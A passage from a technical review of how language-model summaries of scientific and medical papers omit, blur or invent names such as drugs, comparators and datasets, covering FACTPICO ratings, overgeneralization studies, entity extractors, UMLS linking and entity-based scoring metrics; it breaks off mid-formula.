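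### Names in one-sentence summaries

*Not too long do read* reports that most models use fewer names than people do for the length of their summaries, but this looks less serious next to the full counts. The human sentences came from annotated bibliographies, which are reference lists in review articles with comments on important papers. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, summarized the same 35,621 abstracts.

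| Writer | Names per 100 words | Words per summary | Names per summary (approximate) | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 3.5 | 43 | 1.5 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1 | 60 | 2.5 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.5 | 29 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3 | 4.9 | 153 | 7.5 | 22.9 |
| gpt-oss | 6.3 | 62 | 3.9 | 23.8 |
| Researchers | 5.6 | 25 | 1.4 | 15.3 |

The approximate number of names comes from multiplying the previous two columns. The reading grade estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, based on the length of words and sentences.

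Four of the five models wrote at least as many names per summary as the researchers did, because they wrote more words. The averages for Qwen3 and Llama 4 are unreliable, since some of their outputs were extremely long. But Gemma 3, the only model that kept close to the requested length, used about as many names as the researchers. The lower density is therefore weak evidence that models lose names a specialist needs. The count also includes invented and repeated names, so a high total doesn't mean the summary has the right ones.

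People leave names out too. One abstract in the collection introduced DANN, a deep neural network that predicts which genetic variants are harmful and improves on an older program called CADD. The researcher's comment describes "a pathogenicity scoring method" that is a "deep learning (CNN) version of CADD". It omits the name DANN and adds a name the abstract doesn't support. CNN normally stands for convolutional neural network, a particular kind of deep neural network, and the abstract doesn't specify the kind.

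In the bibliography, the omission does little harm because the comment appears beside the full reference. When the same sentence is a free-standing summary in a dataset, a specialist can no longer tell from it what to search for. This human-written sentence, which leaves out the main name, was also one of the five examples given to every model before it generated its own summaries.

### Patients, treatments and comparisons in trial reports

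A randomized controlled trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or to an alternative, such as a placebo. Doctors describe a trial by four elements, known together as PICO: the population (the patients), the intervention (the treatment), the comparator (the alternative) and the outcome (what the researchers measured). Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FACTPICO*, used these elements to check plain-language summaries of 115 trial abstracts. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca, a small model from 2023, each summarized every abstract, which made 345 summaries. Two medical students in their fifth year rated the elements on a four-point scale:

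- 4: accurate
- 3: vague or somewhat inaccurate
- 2: severely inaccurate, or without a critical detail
- 1: missing

They used a similar scale for how well each summary reported the trial's results.

| Element | Alpaca | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.30 | 3.12 |
| Intervention | 3.70 | 3.52 |
| Comparator | 3.42 | 3.20 |
| Outcome | 3.77 | 3.56 |
| Reported results | 3.46 | 3.25 |
| Average | 3.53 | 3.33 |

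Llama-2 did worst, with an average of 3.00. Both models in the table described treatments and outcomes better than patients and comparators.

These averages don't show how often an element was missing. GPT-4's 3.20 for comparators could mean that 73% of its summaries earned a 4 and the other 27% had no comparator, or that 20% earned a 4 and the rest were only vague. The scores also cover more than names, since a summary could lose points for omitting the patients' ages or how many there were. The two raters agreed well on interventions (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on populations (0.56).

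Individual ratings give a better idea of what disappears:

| In the abstract | In the summary | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pegylated interferon and ribavirin for hepatitis C | A 24-week or 48-week "treatment regimen" (Alpaca) | Intervention lacks critical information |
| Riociguat or placebo for high blood pressure in the lungs | Riociguat only (Alpaca) | Comparator missing |
| 84 patients with stones in the ureter | "two groups of people who all had this treatment" (GPT-4) | Population lacks critical information |
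| Haloperidol, 20 mg or 5 mg a day | "bigger or smaller amounts" of haloperidol (GPT-4) | Intervention vague |
| Saline | "saltwater" (GPT-4) | Comparator vague |

The rater pointed out that the treatment in the first case could be anything. A patient with hepatitis C couldn't ask a doctor about it, and a doctor couldn't prescribe it.

If a summary leaves out the comparator, the result can become unintelligible. One trial tested whether several levels of personalized advice on healthy eating worked better than general advice. At one level, participants also learned whether they had a gene variant that affects heart health and makes it important to get enough of the vitamin folate. GPT-4's summary never mentions the general advice. It reports no difference in folate intake between people with and without the risk gene, and concludes that knowing about the gene didn't make people eat healthier.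 Joseph and colleagues judged that the omissions made the trial's actual result impossible to understand.

Some summaries kept the right names but attached the wrong facts to them. In one trial, patients who had keyhole surgery on the kidney needed an average of 107 mg of the painkiller diclofenac, against 682 mg in the other group. Llama-2 wrote that the keyhole operation "needs more medicine to help with pain". In another trial, half of the 80 patients received melatonin and half a placebo, but Llama-2 wrote that all 80 got the medicine. The raters marked 36 contradictions of the source in Llama-2's summaries, 16 in GPT-4's and 11 in Alpaca's, but these totals are rough because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a contradiction. The error in the kidney summary might lead a reader to choose the wrong operation, whereas a reader who learns only of "a treatment regimen" at least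 knows that something is missing.

A language model may miss such losses when it checks a summary. GPT-4's summary of a trial of ketamine to reduce pain after surgery named the drug at the start but then said only that one group got "the medicine" before the operation. The human rater called this vague and noted that it did not make clear that patients received a small injected dose. When GPT-4 rated the same summary, it marked the intervention as accurate and wrote that the dose and the way of giving it were both there. In the best automatic method that Joseph and colleagues tried, GPT-4 extracted the elements first and then rated them. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average human ratings.

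Joseph and colleagues also report a trade-off between simplicity and factuality. Alpaca had the best ratings, but mostly because it deleted text and copied what remained. Its summaries were 0.6 of a school grade harder to read than the abstracts, while GPT-4's and Llama-2's were 2.9 grades easier. The easier summaries also contained more additions that raters judged non-factual (53 from GPT-4 and 57 from Llama-2, against 8 from Alpaca). In one, GPT-4 advised that a morphine injection could better help "granny or grandpa" with arthritis pain.

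Three models are too few to establish a trade-off, and they received different instructions. GPT-4 and Llama-2 had to explain the abstract to a fifth grader, while Alpaca had to simplify it for non-native English speakers. Asking for a child's version encourages phrases such as "the medicine". Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote at almost the same reading level and GPT-4 still scored a third of a point higher.

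In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested three models that are now obsolete, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 200 trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Each model summarized every trial once each for healthcare providers, patients and payers, for a total of 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main failure in all three models. In patient records, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found that missing information was the most common failure.

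The two findings may differ because the documents differed or because the researchers scored the summaries differently. Williams scored the summaries with a model that judges whether one text follows from another. A sentence about "a medicine" follows from a source that names the drug, so this check can miss a vague substitution. So although unsupported claims were the most common error found, newer models may still be losing comparators.

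### How a lost detail widens a claim

General readers often want to know whether a finding applies to them, and the answer depends on details that a summary may omit. Researchers obtain a result under several conditions at once. If A is the set of people who had a certain operation and B the set of people with a certain disease, a finding about patients who meet both conditions covers the intersection

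A ∩ B.

When a summary leaves out the disease, the claim covers all of A, which is usually a much larger group.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives a real example. Researchers compared aspirin with enoxaparin, another drug that prevents blood clots, in people who had a hip or knee replacement because of osteoarthritis. Over 90 days, symptomatic clots were more common with aspirin. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin", and its summary mentioned the operations but left out osteoarthritis and the 90 days. The claim therefore also covers people who need a new hip after a fracture, and it has no time limit.

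The same thing can happen with a dose. An abstract reported that dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary kept the names of the drug and the disease but dropped the doses, the placebo and the duration, so a reader might assume that any usual dose works for as long as a patient takes it. It also left out that the drug had no effect on body mass index, which would matter to anyone hoping to lose weight.

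Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They classed a text as generalized if its conclusions had at least one of three features:

- a statement about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense for a result
- a recommendation to act

They then checked whether summaries had these features more often than the originals. Below are the newer models' results for 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, with any ranges covering three different prompts.

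| Text | Generalized conclusions, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 to 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 to 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 to 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 76 to 93 |

For the last three models, the excess over the original abstracts was between 26 and 73 percentage points, which Peters and Chin-Yee report as overgeneralization rates of 26% to 73%. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones, but all ten date from March 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

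Across the models, instructions not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. DeepSeek's count of these conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

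Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. This figure covers GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but not the Claude models, which did best on abstracts. It also doesn't show that models overstate more than university press officers, who have more reason than medical experts to exaggerate.

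The study measured the scope of claims and did not count names. A summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" could count as generalized even if it kept every name. "The drug lowered blood sugar in the patients studied" would count as restricted, although it names neither the drug nor the disease. Leaving out populations and doses can widen a claim, but the 4.85 figure doesn't show how often such omissions were the cause. Peters and Chin-Yee warn that broad claims could lead doctors to use unsafe treatments, which is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it on doctors.

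In a year-long trial, writers at SciPak, the press team of the journal *Science*, used three prompts to have ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid chatbot, summarize papers they had already covered. According to the interview in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*, they tested about 64 papers, and the average scores for whether a summary was compelling and fit to publish fell between 2 and 3 out of 5. Eisenstadt (2025) concluded in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* that the chatbot "did not meet SciPak's standards".

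Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* includes Eisenstadt's most worrying example. A study had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, and the chatbot offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Every name in the headline has some basis in the study, but the correlation does not support the headline's causal claim.

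The trial is weak evidence about current models. The writers knew which summaries came from the chatbot and compared them with their own work, they barely changed the prompts, and the trial ended before they could test reasoning models. They also did not count names. But Eisenstadt had a good reason for not using outside judges, because only someone who knows the paper will notice if a summary fails to mention that the study was in mice.

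### Readability and precision

Lay readers may gain more from plain words than they lose. Im and Färber have the most direct evidence of a gain. They showed readers an expert-written summary beside GPT-4o-mini's simplified version and collected 92 judgments on each of three questions. Readers chose the simplified version in 73 judgments for understanding and 70 for simplicity. When asked which text sounded more natural, they saw no difference in 42 judgments and chose the expert's in 14.

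The readers came from science and engineering fields outside computer science, so the general public might answer differently. The readers also judged which text was easier but weren't tested on what they understood. Someone outside the field can tell that "an accuracy of 86.6%" is easier to read than an F1 score, but probably can't tell that it is wrong.

Im and Färber observe that replacing terms such as "PCFG", "NP-hard" and "latent variables" with generic paraphrases makes a text easier to read but less precise. In the PCFG-LA summary, however, GPT-4o-mini kept "PCFG" and "NP-hard" and replaced "latent variables" with "hidden elements". It described finding an exact solution as "very complex and difficult (NP-hard)", which gives an outsider the gist and a specialist the exact claim about the problem's computational difficulty.

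Heavy rewriting of this kind can't have been typical either, because the simplified text of the 47 summaries that Im and Färber scored automatically had an average BLEU of 0.95 against the original. BLEU measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the wording was unchanged. The readers' preference is therefore poor evidence that they benefit from losing names.

Plain words also differ from vague words. One of the summaries that Joseph and colleagues collected has "wisdom teeth" where the abstract has "third molars". The rater accepted it as correct, and it is easier to understand while still identifying the same teeth. "Saltwater" for "saline" got a lower rating, but a patient loses almost no information. "Treatment regimen" for interferon and ribavirin is no easier to understand than "two antiviral drugs", and it leaves out what the patients took. A summary for lay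 readers should use a plain word if it identifies the same thing as the name, and otherwise keep the name.

Some names matter most to patients. A patient who takes apixaban needs to know that the weaker result in the invented abstract is for their drug, and can't learn this from a summary that says only "a blood thinner."

The one-sentence summaries in *Not too long do read* suggest that names don't have to make a text hard to read. The researchers' summaries had more names for their length than those of four of the five models, but were easier to read than any model's. Among the models, gpt-oss used the most names for its length and was the hardest to read, while Llama 4 used the fewest and was the easiest. The reading grade depends only on the length of words and sentences, so it can't show whether a reader would know the names. The grades suggest that much of the difficulty in the models'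 summaries came from long sentences and long words other than names.

Restoring technical terms raises the reading grade modestly. In the second part of their study, Im and Färber had computer scientists edit the simplified summaries. Where GPT-4o-mini had written "computer-based dictionary", an editor put back "computational lexicon". The edited texts averaged a reading grade of 13.0, compared with 12.1 for the model's. The target readers never judged the edited versions, so we don't know whether they would have liked them as much as the model's.

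A summary can often include both the name and the plain phrase. In summarizing one of the trials that Joseph and colleagues used, GPT-4 wrote about "a certain type of medicine, called botulinum toxin" and explained whiplash in brackets. A reader who has never heard of the toxin can still follow the sentence, and someone whose doctor has suggested it can tell that the trial is about their treatment. A one-sentence summary, though, may not have room for both.

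## Finding and matching names in the source and the summary

A program that checks for lost or invented names first lists the names in the source and in the summary, then decides which ones match. Mistakes in either step can look like mistakes by the summarizer. If the program misses "apixaban" in the paper, a summary that correctly mentions apixaban will seem to contain an invented name.

### Which kinds of name to look for

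General-purpose NER tools look for the kinds of names that matter in news. Nan and colleagues used one, spaCy, and kept seven of its types: people, organizations, countries and cities, other places, buildings, events, and nationalities or religious and political groups. None of these covers the drugs, the network or the metric in the invented abstract about bleeding. A summary that replaced all of them with vague phrases would pass a check based on these types, because the program would have no names to look for.

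SciERC, the dataset of 500 abstracts that Luan and colleagues annotated, has more suitable entity types. "Artificial neural network" is a method, MIMIC-IV is a material and AUROC is a metric. But the abstracts come from artificial intelligence conferences, and the dataset has no type for drugs or diseases, which at best count as "other scientific terms".

Its sixth type, Generic, covers uninformative expressions such as "model" and "approach", which cause trouble when checking for missing names. Suppose a paper uses the word "approach", as most do, and a summary replaces the name of the paper's method with "a new approach". A program that counts generic expressions as names finds "approach" in both texts and wrongly records that the summary kept a name.

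Berezin and Batura trained their extractor on SciERC. They list Generic as one of its six types and don't mention removing it, so some vague substitutions may have counted as names in their scores. They also mark other ordinary words, "web" and "overload", as names in one of their sample summaries.

Whether generic references are included can change the counts a lot. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) ran a similar extractor on 50 papers about sentiment analysis. It found 23,832 mentions, of which they discarded 6,626 (28%) as generic references to a model or dataset. In *SciNLP*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) excluded such references during annotation by telling the annotators of 60 full papers to label only entities with a concrete meaning.

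Before a program discards generic expressions, it can check whether they refer to a name already given. If a summary names an artificial neural network in its first sentence and writes "the network" in its second, the second expression refers back to the name and isn't a vague substitution for it. Luan and colleagues link such expressions to the name they refer to. A checker can do the same and treat only the unlinked ones as possible substitutions.

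For medical texts, the usual list of concepts is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the U.S. National Library of Medicine maintains. It combines many medical vocabularies and gives each concept an identifier, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share one. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a release with 3.49 million concepts and 17.39 million names for them, from 190 vocabularies. UMLS is a good choice for drugs and diseases, but it can't contain a method that a paper has just introduced. A paper like the one on bleeding needs both medical and computer science types.

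### Choosing an extractor

The program that makes the lists can be an off-the-shelf tool, a model trained on annotated scientific text, or a general language model with written instructions.

scispaCy is a popular off-the-shelf tool for biomedical text. Neumann, King and colleagues (2019), in *ScispaCy*, report that its general detector found 68% of the mentions in its main test collection, and that 70% of what it marked was right. It doesn't assign types, and it also marks verbs and modifiers. The specialized versions are better, with an F1 of 84% for chemicals and diseases.

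Berezin and Batura trained their own extractor, based on the language model RoBERTa, and report a macro F1 of 0.51. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each type, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Most other studies pool all types, which makes the figures hard to compare. Luan and colleagues' first extractor had a pooled F1 of 0.64 on the same dataset, SciERC. Even so, 0.51 is low for a program that has to decide which names a summary kept. Berezin and Batura also used their extractor on arXiv papers, many from fields that SciERC doesn't cover.

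More recent extractors do better. The figures below come from Duan and colleagues, from *Enhancing Scientific Named Entity Recognition via Large Language Models*, and from *PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 317 abstracts about prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD).

| Extractor | Text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HGERE, trained | AI abstracts (SciERC) | 74.9% |
| HGERE, trained | Full papers on language processing (SciNLP) | 79.5% |
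| HGERE, trained | Full AI papers (SciER) | 86.9% |
| BioBERT, trained | PubMed texts, chemicals and diseases only | 92.6% |
| W2NER, trained | Abstracts on prion diseases | 81.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, instructions only | Abstracts on prion diseases | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4, instructions only | Abstracts on prion diseases | 64.9% |

The trained extractors are most accurate on data with only two well-defined entity types and least accurate on SciERC, which has six broad types. People find these decisions hard too. SciERC's annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.77, and the two annotators of the prion abstracts agreed with each other about as well as W2NER agreed with their final annotations (an F1 of 81.8%).

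In all these scores, a phrase counts as correct only if it matches exactly and has the right type, which is stricter than necessary for checking a summary. Verma and colleagues' extractor scored 64.6% by this standard, but 73.4% when partly correct phrases also counted.

Language models that work from instructions have improved since GPT-4, which scored only 25.8% on SciERC. GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better still. Their main weakness in Dao and colleagues' test was leaving names out. Gemma was right about 78% of the phrases it marked but found only 66% of the names, while the trained models found about 80%. A general language model used as a checker can therefore miss names, just as the summarizer it is checking can.

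Someone with a few hundred annotated abstracts should train an extractor, since W2NER was trained on only 247. Someone without them can reasonably start with a language model, given a definition of each type of name.

### Deciding when two names are the same

Every matching rule makes two kinds of mistake. It can match names for different things (a false match), which hides an error, or fail to match two names for the same thing (a missed match), so that the program reports a missing name and an invented one when the summary contains neither error.

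| Rule for a match | False match | Missed match |
|---|---|---|
| The strings are identical | "MS" means mass spectrometry in the paper and multiple sclerosis in the summary | "semeval 2014" and "semeval-2014" |
| The names share any word or sequence of words | "Llama 2" and "Llama 3" | "HER2" and "ERBB2", two names for one gene |
| One is the abbreviation of the other | "RA" stands for right atrium, but the program expands it to "rheumatoid arthritis" | "AUROC" and its full form, if the paper never spells it out |
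| A list gives them as synonyms | "Breast cancer" and "lung cancer", if the list has "cancer" as a name for both | "LoRA" and "low-rank adaptation", if the list is medical |
| They link to the same database entry | "Cold" as a temperature, linked to the common cold | Two names for a dataset that has no entry |

Under the second rule, any part of a longer name counts as support for the full name. Nan and colleagues used this rule to accept "Obama" as support for "Barack Obama". The rule ignores differences in capitalization, and a single very common word such as "the" doesn't count.

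This rule works well for people in the news, who usually appear by surname after the first mention. But when two scientific names share words, the word that differs is often the one that matters. The rule would count "type 1 diabetes" as supported by a paper about type 2 diabetes. It could even accept the wrong database in the invented example from the first section. If the summary contains "eICU database" and the extractor marks both words as the name, the word "database" is enough for a match because the abstract describes MIMIC-IV as a database.

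A stricter version would accept a match only if one name contains the whole of the other. It would still accept "Obama" for "Barack Obama", but would reject Llama 3 for Llama 2 and eICU for MIMIC-IV. However, it would also accept "diabetes" for "type 2 diabetes", even though "diabetes" is less specific. Luan and colleagues' method of combining names across papers similarly merges a rare name into a common one that it contains. That is useful for counting research topics, but here it would hide the loss of the specific name. When the summary's name is shorter, a person or another rule has to check whether it still identifies the same thing.

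Spelling variants are easier to match. Verma and colleagues merged "semeval 2014", "semeval-2014" and plain "semeval", which all refer to a test dataset. Removing the hyphen is safe, but ignoring the year is riskier because SemEval also has datasets from 2015 and 2016.

A program can interpret an abbreviation by looking for its definition in the text. Neumann and colleagues found that abbreviations caused a substantial share of scispaCy's failures to find the right database entry, so they had it replace each abbreviation with the full form given in the text. A summary often has no room for definitions, so a checker should take them from the source and apply them to both texts.

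Lists can also break up names that share a word. If a paper contains "sporadic and familial CJD" and the summary contains "sporadic CJD", the summary's phrase never appears in the paper as a continuous string. Extractors handle such names poorly. In Dao and colleagues' test, the best system had an F1 below 14% on names that were interrupted, overlapping or inside other names.

### Linking names to UMLS

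Linking a name to a database entry should solve the problem of synonyms, because the program compares identifiers instead of words. Koutsomitropoulos, Pyrgas and Andriopoulos, in *Summarization of Biomedical Texts using Keyword Extraction, Pretrained Models and Ontological Evaluation*, used this method on summaries of cancer research. They used scispaCy to find the names in each generated summary and its reference summary, looked up their UMLS identifiers, and compared the two sets. Summaries by BioBART v2 contained 72% of the reference summaries' concepts, and those by BioT5 contained 62%.

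The reliability of such figures depends on how accurate the links are. Zeng and colleagues tested scispaCy and an older program, MetaMap, on 40 answer options from medical exam questions and checked all 219 different links by hand.

| Program | Links | Correct | Too general to be informative | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | 180 | 64 (36%) | 45 (25%) | 71 (39%) |
| scispaCy | 122 | 57 (47%) | 23 (19%) | 42 (34%) |

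Fewer than half of each program's links were correct. Answer options are short and give little context, so the programs may do better on a whole abstract. MetaMap found at least one correct concept for every option, and scispaCy did for 36 of the 40, so most of the errors were extra links. The links that were too general are the UMLS version of the Generic problem, because a vague summary can easily match them. Using both programs together raised the number of correct links to 76 and the number of wrong links to 93.

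If the program makes the same wrong link in the source and the summary, the error adds a false match to the score. If the summary words the idea differently, the program may link it to something else and report a loss. Both errors favor summarizers that copy the source's wording. Koutsomitropoulos and colleagues made their reference summaries by selecting sentences from the abstracts. They note that this may favor models that keep more of the original wording. Part of BioBART's lead may therefore come from copying.

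Linking can also miss a nonsense name. In one of BioT5's outputs, a sentence about the plant compound corilagin begins with "Corrugoervel", which is not in any medical vocabulary. If the program finds no entry for the word, it leaves it out of the comparison, and the correct "corilagin" in the next sentence makes the summary look correct. A checker should keep a separate list of names without an entry and compare them as strings.

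The results also depend on the release of UMLS. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the 2020 release with one from 2021 and changed nothing else, the average number of concepts scispaCy linked per exam question rose from 58 to 72. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same program and release, but 21 of the 25 papers Zeng and colleagues reviewed don't identify the release.

### When the extractor misses 30% of the names

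Suppose the full paper behind the invented abstract contains ten names, and the extractor finds seven of them. A summary reads, "On MIMIC-IV, the AUROC for major bleeding was 0.84 with warfarin and 0.71 with apixaban." The summary has five names, all correct, and the extractor finds them all.

| Names in the paper | On the source list? | In the summary? | The program's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
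| major bleeding, AUROC, warfarin | yes | yes | kept |
| MIMIC-IV, apixaban | no | yes | invented |
| artificial neural network, logistic regression, dabigatran, F1 | yes | no | left out |
| random forest | no | no | none |

The program reports two invented names in a summary that has none, so it calculates a source precision of 3/5, or 60%, instead of 100%. If the extractor missed names at random, the average source precision for perfectly accurate summaries would be 70%. The program also misses one omitted name, because "random forest" is on neither list.

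An extractor can be less likely to miss a name entirely when the source repeats it. If a paper mentions a name three times and the extractor has an independent 30% chance of missing each mention, it misses all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But an extractor that doesn't recognize an unusual name may miss it every time. The false alarms would then fall mostly on rare and new names, and a summarizer that kept those names would score worse than one that used only familiar terms.

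To avoid mistaking real names for invented ones, the program can extract names from the summary and search the full text of the source for each one, rather than compare two lists of extracted names. Nan and colleagues' method already does this. The search finds both MIMIC-IV and apixaban. The program can still miss an invented name if it fails to extract it from the summary, but a person can check a summary quickly.

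Extraction errors make omitted names harder to measure than invented ones. Searching the summary's text for each name extracted from the source prevents some false reports of omission, but the program can't detect the omission of a name it failed to extract from the source.

### Checking a sample by hand

Nan and colleagues checked their name extraction and matching on ten XSum reference summaries and found no mistakes. The summaries contain about two names each, or roughly 21 in total. If the true error rate were 13%, a sample of 21 names would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05), so the check can't rule out a rate just below that. It is also weak evidence of accuracy on scientific text, where names are harder to find.

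For a larger sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct decisions and n is the number of names checked. If the program is right about 80% of the time, 50 names give a margin of 11 percentage points and 250 names give 5. About 250 names is a sensible target for anyone who wants to publish scores or compare summarizers. They should come from at least 100 summaries, because mistakes within one summary tend to have the same cause.

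Checking 50 sentences may be enough if the aim is only to learn whether most of the errors the program flags are real. Verma and colleagues took 50 sentences where their program disagreed with the dataset's labels, and had a person judge them without seeing the label or the program's verdict. The person agreed with the program in 78% of cases, with a 95% range of 64% to 87%.

A sample of only the program's alarms would never include "random forest" in the example above. So someone also has to mark the names in a few passages of each source before seeing the program's list, then count how many the program missed.

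## Scoring kept, missing and invented names

Once a program has listed and matched the names, it can score a summary by counting them. But most scores detect only one kind of error, and some are higher for vaguer summaries. The example below uses the previous section's paper with ten names and assumes that the program finds and matches every name correctly.

| Text | Wording | Names |
|---|---|---|
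| Reference summary | On MIMIC-IV, the network reached an AUROC of 0.84 for warfarin and 0.71 for apixaban. | MIMIC-IV, AUROC, warfarin and apixaban, all in the source |
| Summary A | On eICU, the AUROC for major bleeding was 0.84 with warfarin. | AUROC and warfarin (in the source and the reference), major bleeding (in the source only), eICU (invented) |
| Summary B | A new model predicts a side effect in patients on warfarin. | Warfarin (in the source and the reference) |

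Summary A names the wrong database. This is a serious error, but an editor could fix it by changing one word. Summary B contains no false statements, but it gives a specialist almost no information.

### Precision and recall

Write S, R and G for the sets of names in the source, the reference summary and the generated summary. N is the number of names in a set, and ∩ marks the names that two sets share. Nan and colleagues defined these scores:

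source precision = N(G ∩ S) / N(G)

target precision = N(G ∩ R) / N(G)

reference recall = N(G ∩ R) / N(R)

F1 = 2 × target precision × reference recall / (target precision + reference recall)

"Target" is their word for the reference summary.

| Score | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Source precision | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Target precision | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Reference recall | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
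| F1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Source precision does not penalize missing names, so B gets a perfect score with only one name. Target precision does not penalize them either, and it counts both "major bleeding" and "eICU" as errors because neither is in the reference summary.

Reference recall detects missing names but not invented ones. If A contained ten more invented names, its reference recall would still be 0.50. F1 accounts for both errors and ranks A above B, but it has the same weakness as target precision. Removing the correct "major bleeding" from A would raise its F1 to 0.57, and so would removing the invented "eICU".

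None of the four detects a misplaced name, since they only compare sets of names.

Reference recall also depends on which names the reference summary includes. Another writer might have named the artificial neural network and left out the database. If the reference summary contains names that the source doesn't, a summarizer can raise its score by guessing them. Nan and colleagues avoided this by removing such examples from their test sets, which cut the XSum test set from 11,299 examples to 7,574.

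Three details of the counting can change the results:

- **Repeated names.** A program should count distinct names. If it counts every mention, a version of B that says "warfarin" four times has a reference recall of 4/4.
- **Averages.** A program can average the scores of the summaries, which gives A and B a source precision of 0.875, or pool all the names first, which gives 4/5 = 0.80. Pooling gives more weight to summaries with many names. Nan and colleagues report both, and in their main results the two differ by at most three percentage points.
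- **Summaries without names.** "A new model predicts a side effect" has a source precision of 0/0, which is undefined. A program that skips such summaries leaves the vaguest ones out of the average, and one that scores them as 1.00 rewards them. A report should therefore say how many there were.

### Source recall and the length of the source

Berezin and Batura wanted to measure omission, and compared the summary with the source instead of a reference:

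source recall = N(G ∩ S) / N(S)

A scores 3/10 = 0.30 and B scores 1/10 = 0.10. This ranks them sensibly and doesn't require a reference summary. But the reference summary scores only 0.40, because its writer left out six names on purpose. To score 1.00, a summary would have to include every name in the paper, however minor.

The problem grows with the length of the source. The arXiv papers that Berezin and Batura used average 4,938 words, and their abstracts average 220, or 4.5% as many. By Xiao and Carenini's counts for arXiv, 158 names per paper and 6 per abstract, a typical human-written abstract has a source recall of at most 6/158, or about 0.04. Even an unreadable 220-word abstract with a new name every five words would contain only 44 names and have a recall of about 0.28.

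Yet Berezin and Batura report a source recall of 0.39 for their best summarizer. With 158 names in the source, that would mean about 62 names in each summary. They used a different extractor, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but a difference that large probably has another cause. Their summarizer could read only the first 1,024 tokens, at most about a fifth of an average paper, and they don't say how much of the paper counted as the source. If they counted only the names in the part that the model read, 0.39 is much easier to explain, but the score would then ignore every name that first appears later in the paper.

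Differences in length can distort comparisons between summarizers too. Berezin and Batura print two summaries of one paper on web traffic. The first has about 120 words and a source recall of 0.49, and the second has about 76 words and a source recall of 0.20. The extra length can't explain the whole gap, but it gave the first summary more room for names. Source recall is therefore useful for comparing summaries of the same source at about the same length, but a value such as 0.39 means little by itself.

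### The share of flawed summaries, and names per word

Someone who has to correct summaries may care less about the share of wrong names than about how many summaries contain one. Lamelas (2026), in *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification*, used a score of this kind for rewritten sentences:

share with an unsupported name = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_M) / M × 100%

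M is the number of outputs. H is 1 for an output with at least one name that isn't in the input, and 0 otherwise. For A and B together, the share of outputs with an invented name is 50%. An output with five invented names counts the same as an output with one, and omitted names don't affect the score.

It also rises with the number of names in each output. If every name has an independent 5% chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invented name among n is

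1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% for one name, 19% for four and 64% for twenty. Lamelas ran into a related problem. The small language models in the test often wrote sentences longer than the originals, and Lamelas attributes their higher rate of unsupported names partly to this extra text.

Entity density, the measure behind the comparison of models and researchers in *Not too long do read*, is the number of names divided by the number of words:

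entity density = N(G) / number of words in the summary

A and B both have 11 words, so A has a density of 36 names per 100 words and B has 9. A drop in density can show that a summarizer has become vaguer, and measuring it requires neither a source nor a reference. But density also counts invented names, and extra words lower it even if no name is lost.

### The Entity Hallucination Index

Some researchers have tried to combine all these errors in one number. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, trained a summarizer of meeting transcripts to maximize such an index. Despite its name, a higher Entity Hallucination Index (EHI) is supposed to mean fewer errors. It has two terms for good features, PH and EF, and three for errors:

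EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF),

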